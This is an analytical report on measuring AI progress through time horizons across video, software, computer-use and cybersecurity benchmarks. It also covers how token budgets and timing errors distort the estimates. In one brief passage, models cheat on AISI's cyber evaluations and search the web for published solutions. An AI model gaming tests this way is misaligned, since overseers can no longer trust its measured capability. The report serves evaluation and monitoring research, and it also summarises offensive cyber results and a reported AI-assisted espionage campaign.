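Video-MME tests models with questions about videos of up to an hour. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If its score kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR didn't treat this as a 16-hour horizon. A person with a video player can skip to the relevant part, so the video's length doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer the question. Longer videos also have questions of about the same length, and answering them may take no more steps.

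To test whether the long videos were padded with irrelevant footage, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known payments, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to price. Jobs that pay more should usually take an engineer longer and be harder for models. The result surprised METR because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as other realistic software benchmarks on which longer tasks are clearly harder. In January 2026, Kwa still had no explanation (METR, 2026).

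Human time can also stop predicting difficulty for models on a benchmark where it once did. On GPQA Diamond, questions that take people longer were clearly harder for an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, but barely harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most of them right. METR left out individual results where the relationship had become too weak. A monitor using time horizons therefore has to check the slope of model success against human time for each new generation of models, and use a plain percentage score when the slope flattens.

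### How similar the growth rates are

In every field where METR could estimate a horizon, growth was exponential or slightly faster, and none showed clear signs of slowing. The growth rates were less similar. If two fields start with the same horizon, and one doubles every 3 months like the AIME while the other doubles every 20 months like Tesla's system, the first grows 256-fold in two years and the second 2.3-fold. The resulting gap of more than 100-fold is as large as METR's highest estimate of the gap between software and computer use. Even doubling times of 2 and 6 months, both within METR's main cluster, would produce a 16-fold gap in one year.

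Some of this spread is noise. METR repeated its estimates for the AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench with cruder data and found faster growth each time. The likely reason was missing data on models from early 2024 for the AIME, and the assumed slope for the other two. A two- or threefold difference in doubling time within the cluster may therefore mean little.

The difference between 3 and 20 months is too large to dismiss in the same way, but the 20-month driving figure has its own weaknesses. It tracks only Tesla's system, and the best driving systems may have improved at a different rate. METR thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead, but Waymo didn't publish the data METR needed. People may also have used Tesla's system mainly on roads they expected it to handle.

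Without the Tesla result, the evidence for similar growth comes mostly from programming, mathematics, science questions and computer use. METR called each benchmark's result fairly noisy and put more trust in the overall pattern. It also noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in any of the benchmarks.

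The choice of benchmarks may also have made growth look faster than it is across all work. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for companies to train models on similar ones. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. METR, for example, has said that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. If AI was making no progress in a field, METR would probably have had no benchmark from that field to include.

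Fields with short horizons would be the most useful for testing whether a field that starts behind catches up, keeps pace or stalls, but METR had very few of them. OSWorld was the main one, and METR had only overall scores for it, so its estimated growth rate in 2025 depended on the assumed slope of 0.6.

### Whether computer use kept to the schedule

If software had a time horizon of 100 minutes in early 2025 and computer use had one 50 times shorter, the horizon for computer use was about 2 minutes. Doubling every 4 months from then, it would have reached about 27 minutes by June 2026 and 54 minutes by October 2026. Later results can be used to check this projection.

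Scores on OSWorld rose quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the results that the benchmark's makers have verified, lists the best score among general-purpose models without a separate channel for running code as 43.9% in July 2025, 62.9% in October 2025, 72.1% in March 2026 and 86.0% in August 2026. Epoch AI had forecast in its early essay that scores would pass 85% by the end of 2025. The best verified result by then was 72.6%, from a system that combined two models and chose among ten attempts. The first verified score above 85% came in July 2026, about seven months later than forecast.

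METR's shortcut can roughly convert these scores into changes in the horizon. If all the tasks took people equally long and β were 0.6, going from 43.9% to 86.0% would amount to about 3.4 doublings in a year, or one every three and a half months. That would match the rate in the fields METR had placed ahead of computer use. But if β were 1.2, the same scores would imply a doubling only every seven months.

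XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that made OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in the benchmark in July 2025, so the 42.5% in Epoch AI's essay and the later scores come from different versions of the test. In a detailed review, Epoch AI found that the lab had since changed about another 10% of the task instructions. About 10% of tasks had serious errors, such as a wrong official answer, which makes scores near 90% hard to interpret.

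A model can do much of OSWorld without using a graphical interface the way a person would. Epoch AI found that a model could do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and that in another 30% it could replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. One task asks the model to fill each blank spreadsheet cell with the value above it, which a script can do without using the spreadsheet program. Better programming skill could therefore have produced part of the improvement in computer use, so the two growth rates aren't independent.

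*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, provides a second check with 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a company guide, matching receipts to bank charges and accounting for an email that arrives partway through. When the benchmark came out in June, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. By October, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%, with a second entry for the same model and effort level at 31.4%.

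METR's shortcut can also convert these scores into time horizons, if every job is assumed to take 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 then has a horizon of about 20 minutes, compared with the 27 minutes predicted for June. The two entries for Claude Opus 5 give 39 and 74 minutes, compared with the 54 minutes predicted for October. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, but they suggest that computer use grew at about the predicted rate.

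It hadn't gained on software, though. Software horizons had presumably reached about 16 hours by May 2026, because METR posted its warning about measurements above that length when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page. Sixteen hours is 48 times 20 minutes, so on these rough figures, the gap in mid-2026 was almost the same as the 50-fold gap METR had found in March 2025.

Yuan and colleagues drew a less favourable conclusion about the time horizon, arguing that *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't fit the pattern from software, where success depends mainly on how long a task takes people. Length clearly mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the jobs that take people under 45 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any job that takes more than 163 minutes. But many short jobs were also hard. Judged by average partial credit, only 11% of the jobs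 that people finish in under half an hour were easy for the models, and 44% were hard. For example, one booking site has a moving pop-up that a person closes without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where it was a moment ago.

The evidence on short jobs is thin, since the published percentages imply that there were only nine of them. It shows that a horizon is a less reliable guide to which computer jobs a model can do. But it covers only one generation of models, so it can't show whether computer use is improving faster or slower than software.

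The reasons for failure had changed since the early agents that missed the button. Yuan and colleagues found that newer agents could mostly operate programs and write code. They failed because they forgot a condition in the instructions, overlooked a message that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result. An agent with these faults would also struggle with long projects in other fields. On this benchmark, at least, a test of long-task ability would now reveal more about why agents fail than a test of clicking would. Visual skill still matters for some jobs, including the moving pop-up and reconstructing a part from an engineering drawing.

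### Later comparisons of growth

*Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, compared growth rates across task categories for models answering without written reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days (about 8 to 13 months). At those rates, the gap between the slowest and fastest categories widens by about 45% a year, much less than it would at the rates in METR's table. All the categories also grew more slowly than METR's main cluster.

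Written reasoning may account for some of that difference in speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write code without outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and checked how well each predicted later ones. Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. Two straight lines described the results best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

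Epoch AI cautioned that written reasoning may not be the only cause. Around the same time, companies began giving models more computing power per answer and using much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggested that companies hadn't trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the growth rate. The three measures that did accelerate draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on other kinds of tasks.

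WeirdML is also a programming test, so how fast performance grows may depend less on subject area than on whether companies can score a kind of task automatically and choose to train on it. Nearly all of METR's benchmarks have answers or end results that a program can check, so their doubling times of 2 to 6 months are weak evidence about work that a person has to judge.

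## Purpose-built tests in cybersecurity

METR's nine-benchmark study relied mostly on rough figures for how long tasks take people, and it included no dedicated test of cybersecurity. A test built for one field can avoid these problems because its makers can choose tasks that matter in the field, time people who work in it, and run every model under the same limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, have done this for cybersecurity.

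### What expert timings changed

An earlier study, Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), applied METR's method without expert timings to 552 tasks from five existing or home-made benchmarks. The longer tasks were all capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find text hidden in a deliberately flawed practice system. Peters found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019. The best models of June 2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software.

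Peters, a software engineer who did the work as a hobby, had real human times for only one of the five benchmarks, which supplied 40 tasks. These were the times of the first team to solve each puzzle in an international competition. Peters estimated nearly all the other times, often with help from an AI model. In a later discussion, Peters agreed that the winners' speed might explain much of why the horizon was so short. Such an error would shorten every model's horizon but would not change the doubling time.

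Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, then planned a better version, with several attempts per task, flaws from real software and time estimates from a professional. Peters reports in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a grant page with later updates, that the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research and to a study with ten security practitioners. Lyptus Research's call for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to their skills.

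The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon on 291 tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, had horizons of about three hours.

The newer Lyptus study changed the estimates of both the time horizon and its growth rate. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, compared with 5 months in Peters's earlier study. Much of the difference comes from the oldest models. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at about 30 seconds, while extending Peters's trend backwards from 6 minutes implies well under a tenth of a second. Peters had entered a score of zero for GPT-2 on all the puzzles without running it, and had no record-setting models between March 2022 and June 2024, so the early part of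 that trend was based on very little data.

The measured horizon changed even more. At Peters's growth rate, a 6-minute horizon in June 2025 would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus measured three hours, ten times as long. Lyptus's slower and more realistic human times probably explain some of the difference. Faster progress and more generous limits might also explain some of it, since Peters had stopped each attempt at a puzzle after 15 or 25 tool calls.

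### The AI Security Institute's series

AISI measures horizons on its own suite of "narrow" cyber tasks, each a single problem in a self-contained practice system. It rates their difficulty from the level of a technically able beginner, such as a data analyst, to that of an expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that experts had made timed attempts at more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, AISI uses experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take.

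AISI reports the 80% horizon and allows each model 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task, counting everything the model reads and writes during an attempt. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were far above both trends.

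AISI couldn't tell how far above, because the two models had nearly exhausted the suite. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. AISI had almost no tasks hard enough to show where the models' success rate would drop to 80%. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation.

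Some of the successes may be the result of cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and Peters had caught models searching the web for published solutions. When a model looks up an answer, its measured horizon overstates its ability. If newer models cheat more often, the measured growth rate is also too high.

The table sets the cybersecurity results beside AISI's own calculation of METR's software trend.

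| Series | Field | Human times | Success rate | Limit per attempt | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Cybersecurity | Mostly estimated | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on puzzles | 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cybersecurity | Study with ten professionals | 50% | 2 million tokens | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
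| METR, calculated by AISI | Software | Mostly timed in the original suite | 80% | METR's own limits | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

### How the token budget changes the result

Lyptus measured GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Raising the token budget alone added about 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at the recent growth rate Lyptus estimated.

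AISI found the same effect in its newest horizon estimates, published in *More compute, more capability* around the start of July 2026. The best models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, because it is longer than any task in the suite. In May, AISI had said that horizons were impossible to calculate without the token cap because the models hardly ever failed. The later analysis used a penalised logistic curve, which keeps the estimate finite even when failures are that rare.

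Larger budgets matter because longer tasks use more tokens. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the tokens used with the time a person needs. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^p, with p between about 0.7 and 1.0

If p is 1, an agent uses twice as many tokens on a task that takes a person twice as long. An hour-long task typically uses millions of tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a monitor may record a failure when the model has only run out of tokens. The relationship between task length and token use is loose, though, since Mythos Preview solved tasks that take a person eight hours or more with fewer than 2.5 million tokens.

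Running out of tokens can't be the only reason models fail. If it were, a budget 20 times larger would, by this formula, lengthen the horizon at least 20-fold, but AISI saw only a sevenfold increase.

The budget also affects the growth rate, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. Newer models usually pulled further ahead when the budget was large. For cyber models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a trend doubles every 4.7 months, one that is 60% steeper would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

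In McFadyen and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, the models could submit answers repeatedly and were told each time whether they were right. Extra tokens help more with this feedback than in a real operation, where feedback is often poor.

METR (2026) concludes that where spending more raises scores substantially, the measure must account for spending. The right budget depends on the threat. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets show what a well-funded attacker could achieve, while results at small budgets show what someone with little money could. A fixed cap is still useful for comparing models over time, but a government that reads the 2-hour figure as the limit of what these models can do would underestimate them by a factor of seven.

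### What the match with software shows

AISI calculated that METR's 80% software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own doubling time for cybersecurity was 4.7 months. If both are right, the software horizon grows about 24% a year relative to the cybersecurity horizon, which is too little to detect with so few models. The recent results therefore fit the equal-growth case.

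The match between the two trends is weak evidence that the same would hold in biology or law. Security work consists largely of reading, writing and taking apart software, and AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader set of skills. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, so the two trends are partly based on the same kind of task. Heavy investment in programming could also have produced the match, even if no single general ability drives both trends.

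The match also depends on AISI's choice of token budget and on the timing of the comparison. With the larger token budget, the cyber trend is much steeper, and AISI has no software trend at that budget to compare it with. In November 2025, AISI's estimate for cybersecurity was 8 months, about twice METR's figure for software. A monitor comparing them then would have concluded that the gap was growing 2.5-fold or more each year and that cybersecurity needed its own growth measurement. Three months later, the difference had almost disappeared.

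### Whether a general measure would have warned of the 2026 jump

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, and Mythos Preview arrived seven months later. By a rough calculation, the horizon would have grown in that time to 29 minutes at AISI's November estimate of 8 months per doubling, 45 minutes at AISI's later cyber estimate of 4.7 months, and 54 minutes at METR's mid-2025 estimate for software of about 4 months. The best models in spring 2026 actually reached roughly 2 hours at the same token cap.

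The software trend would have given a better forecast than the cyber trend available at the time, but that forecast would still have been too low by more than half. The new models were more than six months ahead of the 4.7-month trend. The calculation is crude because it starts from one model and AISI changed its fitting method between the two measurements.

There had been a hint in the cyber results. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, notes that the two best models in the Lyptus study were already above both of the study's trend lines. Those models came out two months before Mythos Preview. But two results above the trend lines could have been noise.

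The jump hardly showed in METR's software trend, where AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. The model may have improved more at hacking than at software in general, or METR's tasks may have become too easy to show the improvement, as METR's 16-hour warning suggests.

AISI's cyber ranges gave better warning. These are simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a complete, long attack. AISI doesn't calculate horizons from them, because in May it had only two. One of them, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, compared seven models on the two ranges. Performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the token budget and showed no sign of a plateau. Because the score counted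 completed steps, it showed models getting closer to the end before one of them reached it. Mythos Preview completed the range in April. No model AISI tested has done so with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 2.5 million would not have revealed this capability.

Mythos Preview continued to improve after its release. A newer version that AISI received later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Testing each model only once, at release, would miss this kind of improvement whether the test is general or specific.

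Specialists with good tests can still be surprised. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results from its hardest range so far, a better-protected network with no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successors succeeded in every completed run, GPT-6 Astra in 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range had taken five months to build and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

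*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At the same price per token, a run that reached AISI's standard token cap would cost about $6. The result is a limited guide to real attacks because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

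Even a model with a short horizon can contribute to real harm, because people can divide an operation it could not complete alone into short pieces and step in when it goes wrong. Peters recounts that in November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that its AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the time of the campaign, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks.

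For early warning, it may help to separate detecting that a new model is stronger from finding out what it can do. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But it was hard to predict from older models which new tasks a model would unlock. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though their average performance is better. A monitor could therefore use small general tests to decide when to run larger ones, but would have to test directly whether a model can break into a protected network.

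### Fields less like software

Cybersecurity is a fairly easy case for a general measure because it has much in common with software. Biology, law, finance and office work would be harder, and the AISI and Lyptus figures don't cover them. AISI has checked the link between human time and tokens only in cybersecurity and software, and lists whether it holds more widely as an open question.

Results from medicine suggest that a larger token budget doesn't improve performance in every field. McFadyen and colleagues included HealthBench, a set of health conversations that a model grades against criteria written by doctors. Every model's performance levelled off within the budget testers usually allow. But on two software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own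 work, such as by running a program, and help little where feedback is weak or absent.

If that is right, the measured gap between two fields depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows. A larger token budget would raise the measured level in cybersecurity and leave it almost unchanged in a field with poor feedback. Because newer models gain the most from extra tokens, it would also make cybersecurity appear to advance faster than the other field. A monitor could find that the two fields advance equally fast at one budget but not at another.

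HealthBench can't show how fast time horizons grow in medicine, because it awards points for good answers and doesn't record how long the work takes people. A horizon study in medicine, law or biology would need to time practitioners doing the tasks, as AISI and Lyptus did for cybersecurity. It would probably also need people to judge much of the work. It would need many tasks longer than a working day, since six such tasks were too few for AISI to measure the models of spring 2026.

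## Whether task length is a sound common yardstick

The comparisons between software, computer use and cybersecurity all use an hour of human work as their common unit. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls the hoped-for result an "omnibenchmark", a single scale for roughly any model on roughly any task. The scale works only if the time a task takes people tracks how hard it is for AI, and does so in much the same way in every field.

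Comparing levels demands more of the unit than comparing growth. To compare levels, a monitor has to assume that an hour-long biology task is about as hard for AI as an hour-long software task. To compare growth, it is enough that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty in both fields, even if the biology tasks are harder at every length. A simple formula shows why:

T = s / g

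Here T is a field's doubling time in months, s is the difficulty that each doubling of human time adds, and g is the ability AI gains per month, in the same units as difficulty. A field with s = 1 and g = 0.25 has a doubling time of four months. So does a field with s = 0.5 and g = 0.125, although AI gains ability there only half as fast.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's fitting method treats s as constant across all task lengths. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Their fuller model also estimated each task's difficulty individually, based on which AI models solved it. Examiners use similar statistics, known as item-response theory, to estimate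 question difficulty and student ability together.

The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. So a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

A flexible curve will always fit its own data better than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian held back a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the families they had held back. Both of their statistical models scored better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

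A flat stretch could mislead a monitor. Suppose ability rises steadily and the horizon normally doubles every four months, but each doubling between 2 and 30 minutes adds only a quarter of the usual difficulty. The horizon would cross that stretch in about 4 months instead of the usual 16. The monitor would see the horizon double every month and then slow down sharply, even though the underlying rate of progress never changed.

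This matters for comparisons between fields because their horizons have moved through different ranges. METR's July 2025 comparison implied horizons of about 2 minutes for computer use and 100 minutes for software. By mid-2026, the rough estimates were 20 minutes and 16 hours. Both had risen about tenfold, but if the software curve also applied to computer use, nearly all of the computer-use gain would lie in the flat stretch, and AI would have gained much less ability in computer use than in software. The computer-use estimates also came from two benchmarks, one with jobs of about two minutes and one with jobs of about 1.6 hours, so they depend heavily on how much harder the longer jobs are.

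But the flat stretch may be a peculiarity of METR's suite. LiveCodeBench's problems mostly fall inside the flat stretch, yet METR found an unusually steep slope on them. The human times for these problems were rough guesses, which may partly explain the steepness. Still, if s can differ this much between two sets of programming tasks, we have little reason to assume it is the same in biology and law. To test this directly, researchers could give the same models tasks from several fields, estimate each task's difficulty from the results, and draw a separate curve for each field. Nguyen and Fithian's procedure would allow this and would also work with measures other than human time, which they suggest may not be the best measure for robotics.

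METR's software trend held up surprisingly well in the re-analysis. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's line may therefore track growing ability well even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian think the match is so close because each ability estimate uses the model's results at every task length, so one flat stretch has little influence. A benchmark whose tasks all take 10 or 20 minutes would lack that protection.

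### Errors in the human times

Even a perfect curve would depend on accurate human times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates, which METR used where it had to, fall within a factor of 4.

METR's calculation treats human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. A systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the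 horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time holds up because an error that affects every task equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The same reasoning applies to many disputes about whom to time. For example, *WeirdML time horizons* uses AI estimates of how long a researcher would take without AI, and notes that METR let people use language models on its machine learning research tasks. According to the post, this difference probably affects horizons more than doubling times.

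An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the steepness of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had more skilled people work on the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but could not test this. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that this kind of error could have little effect on the long-run trend because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. That is about 13 doublings, so an error that grows to a factor of two over the whole range would change the doubling time by only about 8%.

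Estimates of recent growth are less robust to errors in task length. Kwa relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the measured horizon rose from about 1 hour to about 12, doubling every 3.3 months. If METR's figures for the long tasks are double the true values and those for the short tasks are right, the later horizon was 6 hours and the doubling time was 4.6 months.

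Growth rates are therefore better supported than levels, at least over several years and a wide range of task lengths. Large gaps between fields can remain even after allowing for the timing errors. If two fields' horizons were each off by a factor of 2.3, in opposite directions, the ratio between them would be off by a factor of about 5. A 50-fold gap between software and computer use could then be between 9-fold and 265-fold. At four months per doubling, computer use would be 13 to 32 months behind software, compared with METR's estimate of about two years. But the smaller gaps within METR's cluster of science, mathematics and programming benchmarks, whose horizons ran from about 50 to 200 minutes, could disappear or change direction.

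Nathan Witkin, who criticised METR's work in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, doubts that the other benchmarks support even the growth rates. In a reply to a reader, he argued that they share METR's faults: many rely on guesses of how long tasks take people, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. Tuning is a more serious problem than the guessed times because it could speed up growth on every benchmark at once, while the guesses mostly affect the estimated task lengths rather than how fast they grow.

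### Too few long tasks

In December 2025, the pseudonymous writer shash42 complained in *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 tasks covered the range from 1 to 4 hours, where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train its models on similar work.

With 14 tasks in that range, a single task can change the result substantially. A model that always solves 7 and always fails the other 7 has a success rate of 50%. If it learns to solve one more, the rate rises to 57%, which would lengthen its horizon by almost 40%, assuming a slope of 0.6 and no other data. METR's fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the effect.

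shash42 also wondered whether the logistic curve was distorting the results. In the comments on the post, one reader replied that many other curves fit the data reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend. Another pointed to the error bars that METR had published all along. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa accepted part of the criticism a month later, writing that the number of tasks had originally been fine but that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem.

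These replies defend the long-run trend well. They give less support for using task length to judge whether one company's newest model is ahead of another's, or how much a field has advanced in the past few months. They also don't address the concern about training, because a company that trained on the published topics would raise its model's horizon whichever curve METR used.

METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but models soon caught up with them. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, which is about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The suite had 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

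Near the top of the suite's range of task lengths, better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. METR's note on modelling describes an experiment that changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also declines more slowly on long tasks, where the suite has nothing over 30 hours to constrain it. Removing the short-task failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

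The 80% horizon is in even more doubt. In the same experiment it nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, and METR found that some reasonable alternative curves would also double it. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues instead that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. In Moss's view, this shifts the level of the horizons but changes forecasts by no more than about a year. But AISI reports its cybersecurity results as 80% horizons, so comparing their level with that of software horizons relies on a kind of figure that could be wrong by a large factor.

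By May 2026, when METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, the suite could no longer measure how far ahead software was. The mid-2026 estimate of a 50-fold gap between software and computer use, apparently unchanged from the previous year, assumed a software horizon of 16 hours. If the true horizon was 32 hours, the gap had doubled. METR has since turned to other evidence, which Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026.

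### Staying power and knowledge

The case for using long tasks as a general measure assumes that they test a model's ability to sustain a chain of actions, which would help in any field. But models might also fail long tasks because those tasks are more likely to require something they can't do. A model that fails through random slips should sometimes succeed when it repeats a task near its limit, whereas one that lacks a necessary skill should fail every time.

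METR's data look more like the second pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If each attempt were independent and the success rate depended only on how long the task takes humans, the figure would be about 60%. Much of the outcome therefore depends on something about the task other than its length.

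Some analysts have tried to use the shape of the horizon curve to infer how failures happen. Toby Ord first found that the curve fits a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. After fitting more flexible models, Ord and others concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape.

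Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy. An agent's chance of success halves with every 15 minutes of task length on the hard ones and every 8 hours on the easy ones, so the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task. The average success rate is then about 74% on 15-minute tasks, 49% on 1-hour tasks and 42% on 2-hour tasks. It drops 26 percentage points over the first 15 minutes but only 7 over the second hour. The risk seems to fall with time because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour, so most of the remaining successes are on easy ones.

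Zhao shows that repeated attempts can help distinguish between the explanations. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, succeeding at two half-hour tasks in a row should be as likely as succeeding at one hour-long task, since both involve an hour at the same risk. Succeeding at both short tasks should be more likely than succeeding at the long one if the risk rises as work goes on, and less likely if it falls.

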